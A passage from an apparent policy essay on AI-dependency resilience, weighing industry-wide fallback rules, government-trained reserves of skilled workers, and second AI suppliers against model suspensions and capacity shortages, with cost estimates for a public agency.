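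A company pays the whole cost of maintaining a fallback, but its customers bear much of the harm if it doesn't have one. A competitor that dropped its fallback could also charge less. A rule for the whole industry would remove that advantage, much as Japan's compulsory order to save electricity assured companies that their rivals were saving too. Customers would then pay for the fallbacks through higher prices, and taxpayers would pay for those in public hospitals.

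Governments may have to pay some of the cost in any case, because a company can't hire people whom nobody has trained. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, argues that students won't spend years and thousands of dollars on skills that they expect AI to make worthless. Price recommends government programmes to train people and preserve skills in essential occupations, as a kind of reserve force. Price's example is COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running, and were lucky that enough of them were still able and willing to work.

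Pendleton and colleagues argue that safeguards must come soon, before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that removing it becomes impractical or too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The argument is strong for staffing, because training 30 caseworkers is much harder once nobody is left to teach them.

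The industry is meanwhile asking for more AI. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), based on four discussions with nearly 70 participants, the OT Cyber Coalition calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy. Its 18 recommendations also cover using AI to defend industrial control systems, which may protect well against attackers but would give operators another dependency to plan for.

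### When a second supplier is enough

If the agency loses a single model, a second AI supplier is cheaper than a large human reserve, which would be a waste of money for this kind of disruption. Suppose the agency pays £100,000 a year to keep another model connected and tested, and loses its main supplier for 19 days once in ten years. During those days, the second model would decide 7,000 more applications a day than the staff could, and each extra decision would cost about £7.50 on average. Most developers moved from Fable 5 to another model within a day, and applicants might not notice a similar switch.

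A second supplier is useless under a general order against AI, and it can also fail under a narrower one, such as an order against all models above a certain level of ability. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request in the same month as the Fable 5 suspension. Two suppliers in one country therefore offer less protection than they appear to. A second supplier also does not help if it resells the first one's model, or if its own model shares the flaw that led to the withdrawal.

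Other customers may switch suppliers at the same time. If a supplier with 40 per cent of the market stopped, the others would need two-thirds more computing capacity to serve its customers, the same increase that Japanese brewers faced when Asahi stopped shipping. They would probably ration access, and a hospital could have to wait behind an advertising agency. The joint CI Fortify guidance tells operators to check whether their contracts give them priority for support in a crisis. A hospital could ask a second AI supplier for similar priority, but this would not help if the government had shut down that supplier too.
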